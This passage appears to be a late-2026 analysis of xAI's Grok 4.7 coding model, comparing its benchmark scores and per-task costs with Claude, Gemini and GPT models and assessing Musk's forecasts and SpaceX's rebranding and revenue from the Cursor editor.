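Replying to Cognition's post, Musk said Grok 4.7 would surpass all existing models. He had said it would have 2.1 trillion parameters, 40% more than the base model he had announced before Grok 4.5. xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, about nine days late and at the same price per token. The company had trained it for longer on harder problems, many of which take hours to complete.

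SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares it with two of its main rivals:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (real GitHub issues) | 71.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| CursorBench 4.0 (long tasks in Cursor) | 46.3% | 51.8% | 41.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (jobs of several hours) | 38.0% | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 56.4% | 39.4% |

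The company's own figures on launch day showed that Musk's forecast was wrong, but also that Grok had improved. Its score on DeepSWE had risen from 53% to 71% in 75 days, and it was now level with its rivals on a test that neither SpaceX nor Cursor controls.

Grok still trailed on Terminal-Bench, where it finished 38% of the jobs and Fable 5.1 finished 58%. An engineer who mostly hands over short repairs might not notice a difference between the two models, but companies pay the most for the long jobs.

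The electrical engineering result lends some support to Musk's December 2025 claim that Tesla's chip designers preferred Grok. They were using a much older version, so the result doesn't prove him right, but a model can plausibly be ahead in circuit design while behind in ordinary software.

On CursorBench, Grok was about two months behind Anthropic when Grok 4.7 came out. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on version 4.0, close to the 46.6% of Opus 5, which had been on Cursor's leaderboard since July. If xAI was seven months behind in mid-March, as Wildeford estimated, it had made a little over eleven months of progress in about six, or 1.8 times the leaders' pace. This figure is rough, because Wildeford's estimate covered AI in general and the September estimate comes from a single coding test. But to catch up by the end of the year, as Musk forecast, xAI needed 1.7 times the leaders' pace, which looked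 achievable in September.

### Where Grok stands in December

xAI hasn't released a stronger coding model since. In late November, Cursor's *Grok 4.7 の紹介*, a product page, still presented Grok 4.7 as the top model for long coding jobs. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 in the autumn, and Google brought out several versions of Gemini 4.

The table below shows scores and costs from Cursor's CursorBench 4.1 leaderboard as of 1 December. The last column is again the cost divided by the share of tasks solved.

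| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 | $16.31 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 | $78.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 | $20.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 54.5% | $3.87 | $7.10 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 | $20.97 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 | $2.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 | $18.58 |

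Grok 4.7 was about 17 points behind the best Gemini model and 13 behind Fable 5.2. Its best entry was in 22nd place, but most models appear several times with different settings, and only seven models ranked above it, all from Google or Anthropic. A 17-point gap is far too large to be chance, and any bias the test's owner has should favour Grok.

In August, Musk could argue that Grok was nearly as good as the best models and far cheaper, but in December, 16 of the 21 entries above Grok 4.7 also cost less per task. Haiku 5.5, a small Claude model, solved practically the same share of tasks at a ninth of the cost. On these figures, Grok 4.7's best setting isn't a sensible choice at any budget, unless a customer needs its speed or gets it as part of a subscription.

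Grok 4.7 cost $10.19 per task despite its low token prices. Cursor counted about 90,000 tokens per task, which would cost only 54 cents even if xAI charged for all of them at the output price of $6 per million. Most of the $10.19 must therefore come from tokens outside that count, probably the conversation that the harness sends back to the model at each step. Grok 4.7 took 110 steps per task, while Grok 4.6 took 62 and cost $5.26. xAI seems to have achieved most of the improvement through longer runs, which raised the cost per task even though token prices stayed the same.

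#### OpenAI's missing models

Cursor's table has no results for OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including the latest, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI withheld new models from Cursor until the two sides made their agreement on 2 December, so Cursor may add them soon. Grok beats GPT-5.6 Sol in the table, but that model is now old, so the result is little evidence of how Grok compares with OpenAI's current models.

Cursor's product page compares Grok 4.7 with the first GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, which tests office work rather than coding. Grok scored 1,695 and Astra 1,542, on a scale like the one for chess ratings. Cursor didn't say which setting it used for Astra, so Astra may not have been tested at its best setting.

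GPT-6 Astra scored 70.7 on a coding test from Kotlin, a programming language, against 75.3 for Opus 5.5 and 73.7 for Fable 5.1. If Astra is generally only a few points behind Opus 5.5, it is probably ahead of Grok 4.7 too, which trails Opus 5.5 by almost ten points on Cursor's test.

That inference is shaky because models can rank differently on different tests. With both models on their "high" setting, Gemini 4 Argon, another version of Google's model, scored 55.0 on the Kotlin test, 20 points below Opus 5.5, but was two points ahead on CursorBench 4.1. For these Kotlin scores, Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code and Gemini in Google's Antigravity, so the harness may explain much of the difference. Grok might also score better or worse outside Cursor.

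#### Waiting for Grok 5

xAI's next large model is Grok 5. In November 2025, Musk told investors that it would be the smartest AI in the world "by a significant margin", with 6 trillion parameters, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported. By August 2026 the target was a release before the end of the year, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models. xAI hadn't released it by the start of December.

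Grok 5 would have almost three times as many parameters as Grok 4.7, so it could be much better. But it would cost more to run, and Grok's costs are already a problem. It will need to handle long tasks better as well as have more knowledge.

### How did Musk's forecasts turn out?

Musk made several forecasts that Grok would match or beat its rivals. None has come true in coding so far, although the deadlines for two have not passed.

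| Date | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 5 will be the smartest AI by a significant margin | Open, since xAI hasn't released it |
| February 2026 | Close to Claude in coding by April, equal by May, perhaps ahead by June | Missed; Grok 4.5 was still 17 points behind on DeepSWE in July |
| 11 March 2026 | Ahead in coding by the middle of the year | Missed, for the same reason |
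| 14 March 2026 | Caught up in AI generally during 2026 | Nearly true in August; unlikely in coding by the end of the year without a new model |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.7 will surpass all existing models | Missed at launch |

Judging Musk's predictions by how late they were is more generous. On DeepSWE, Grok drew level with its main rivals on 21 September, about four months after Musk's date for equality with Claude. That isn't bad for a company that had just lost all its founders except Musk. Grok hasn't drawn level on CursorBench 4.0 or Terminal-Bench 4.0.

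Musk's forecasts also went wrong in a consistent way, apparently because he compared the next Grok with its rivals' current models rather than the next ones it would have to compete with. He acknowledged that Anthropic might soon release improved models but still expected Grok 4.7 to come out ahead. By October, Opus 5.5 led Grok 4.7 by more than eleven points on CursorBench.

On the same measure as before, Grok's lag had grown to at least four months by December, because its newest model was about as good as a Claude model from July. Part of that is timing, since any company's lag grows by a month for every month it releases nothing, and a good new model can eliminate the lag immediately. We should therefore give more weight to the two-month lag at the launch of Grok 4.7, and wait to see what xAI releases next.

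### Cursor becomes Grok Build

On 30 November SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build, after xAI's own coding tool. The company said it had also rewritten the editor from scratch, and that it was now 3 to 10 times faster and used less memory, but gave no details of how it measured this. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes new ways for teams to work together and for several agents to run at once.

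Users will notice fewer changes than they might expect from a complete rewrite. According to Ehsan, the company says "the core app experience is unchanged", including the code editor and the choice of models. Prices and subscription plans also stay the same. A new version of the window for managing agents is in public testing. From 7 December, teams that call the agent from chat programs such as Slack will have to type "@Build" instead of "@Cursor", but their existing scripts will keep working.

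xAI's older Grok Build, the terminal tool, survives as a companion to the editor, with Cursor's harness inside it. IDC had called Cursor's harness "outstanding" in September and expected SpaceX to combine it with Grok.

Despite its name, Grok Build sells Claude and Gemini. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said that the company was "continuing to double down" on offering a choice of models, and there are good commercial reasons to believe him. Seven models from Google and Anthropic beat Grok on Cursor's own test, so removing them would immediately make the product much worse. Programmers can switch to Claude Code or Codex in an afternoon, and the new name already gives them a reason to doubt that the editor is still neutral.

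The company can promote Grok without removing other models from Cursor. Cursor includes a generous allowance of Grok in its plans, and doubled it for a week when Grok 4.5 came out. A developer who has used up the allowance for Claude may turn to Grok for the easy jobs, as an engineer at Tesla might under the spending cap. A rise in Grok's share of use in the editor could therefore be due to the allowance, the name or the model itself.

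The choice of models will be easier to defend while Grok is behind. If Grok 5 turns out to be the best coding model, SpaceX will have more reason to steer customers towards it and less to lose by doing so.

### $608 million in seven weeks

Cursor has sold well since SpaceX bought it. Ehsan reported that it brought in $608 million between 14 August, when the purchase closed, and 30 September. At that rate, it would bring in about $4.6 billion in a full year. Cursor made up 8% of the AI segment's revenue for the quarter, although SpaceX owned it for only about half the quarter.

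Cursor's growth reflects success in selling a tool, and most of it isn't SpaceX's doing. Cursor's annual revenue was already about $4 billion in June, according to Fortune, before Grok 4.5 existed. When a customer pays Cursor to run Claude, the payment presumably counts as Cursor's revenue, even though part of it goes to Anthropic, so Cursor could keep growing quickly even if none of its customers chose Grok.

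SpaceX recorded a purchase price of $42.5 billion for Cursor, plus $23.4 billion in share awards that Cursor's employees earn only by staying. If they earn the awards over four years, a common period, the awards will cost almost $5.9 billion a year, more than Cursor's current annualized revenue. A better Grok would help profits, because SpaceX could keep money that it now pays to other model makers.

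To judge Grok by its sales, we would need to know how much customers spend on it at full price when they can also choose Claude or Gemini from the same menu. Cursor must have this figure, but SpaceX hasn't published it. It would be a harder test than any benchmark, because customers would be spending their own money and judging the model on their own code. For now, the revenue shows that SpaceX bought a popular editor, whose in-house model is still some way behind the best on benchmarks.
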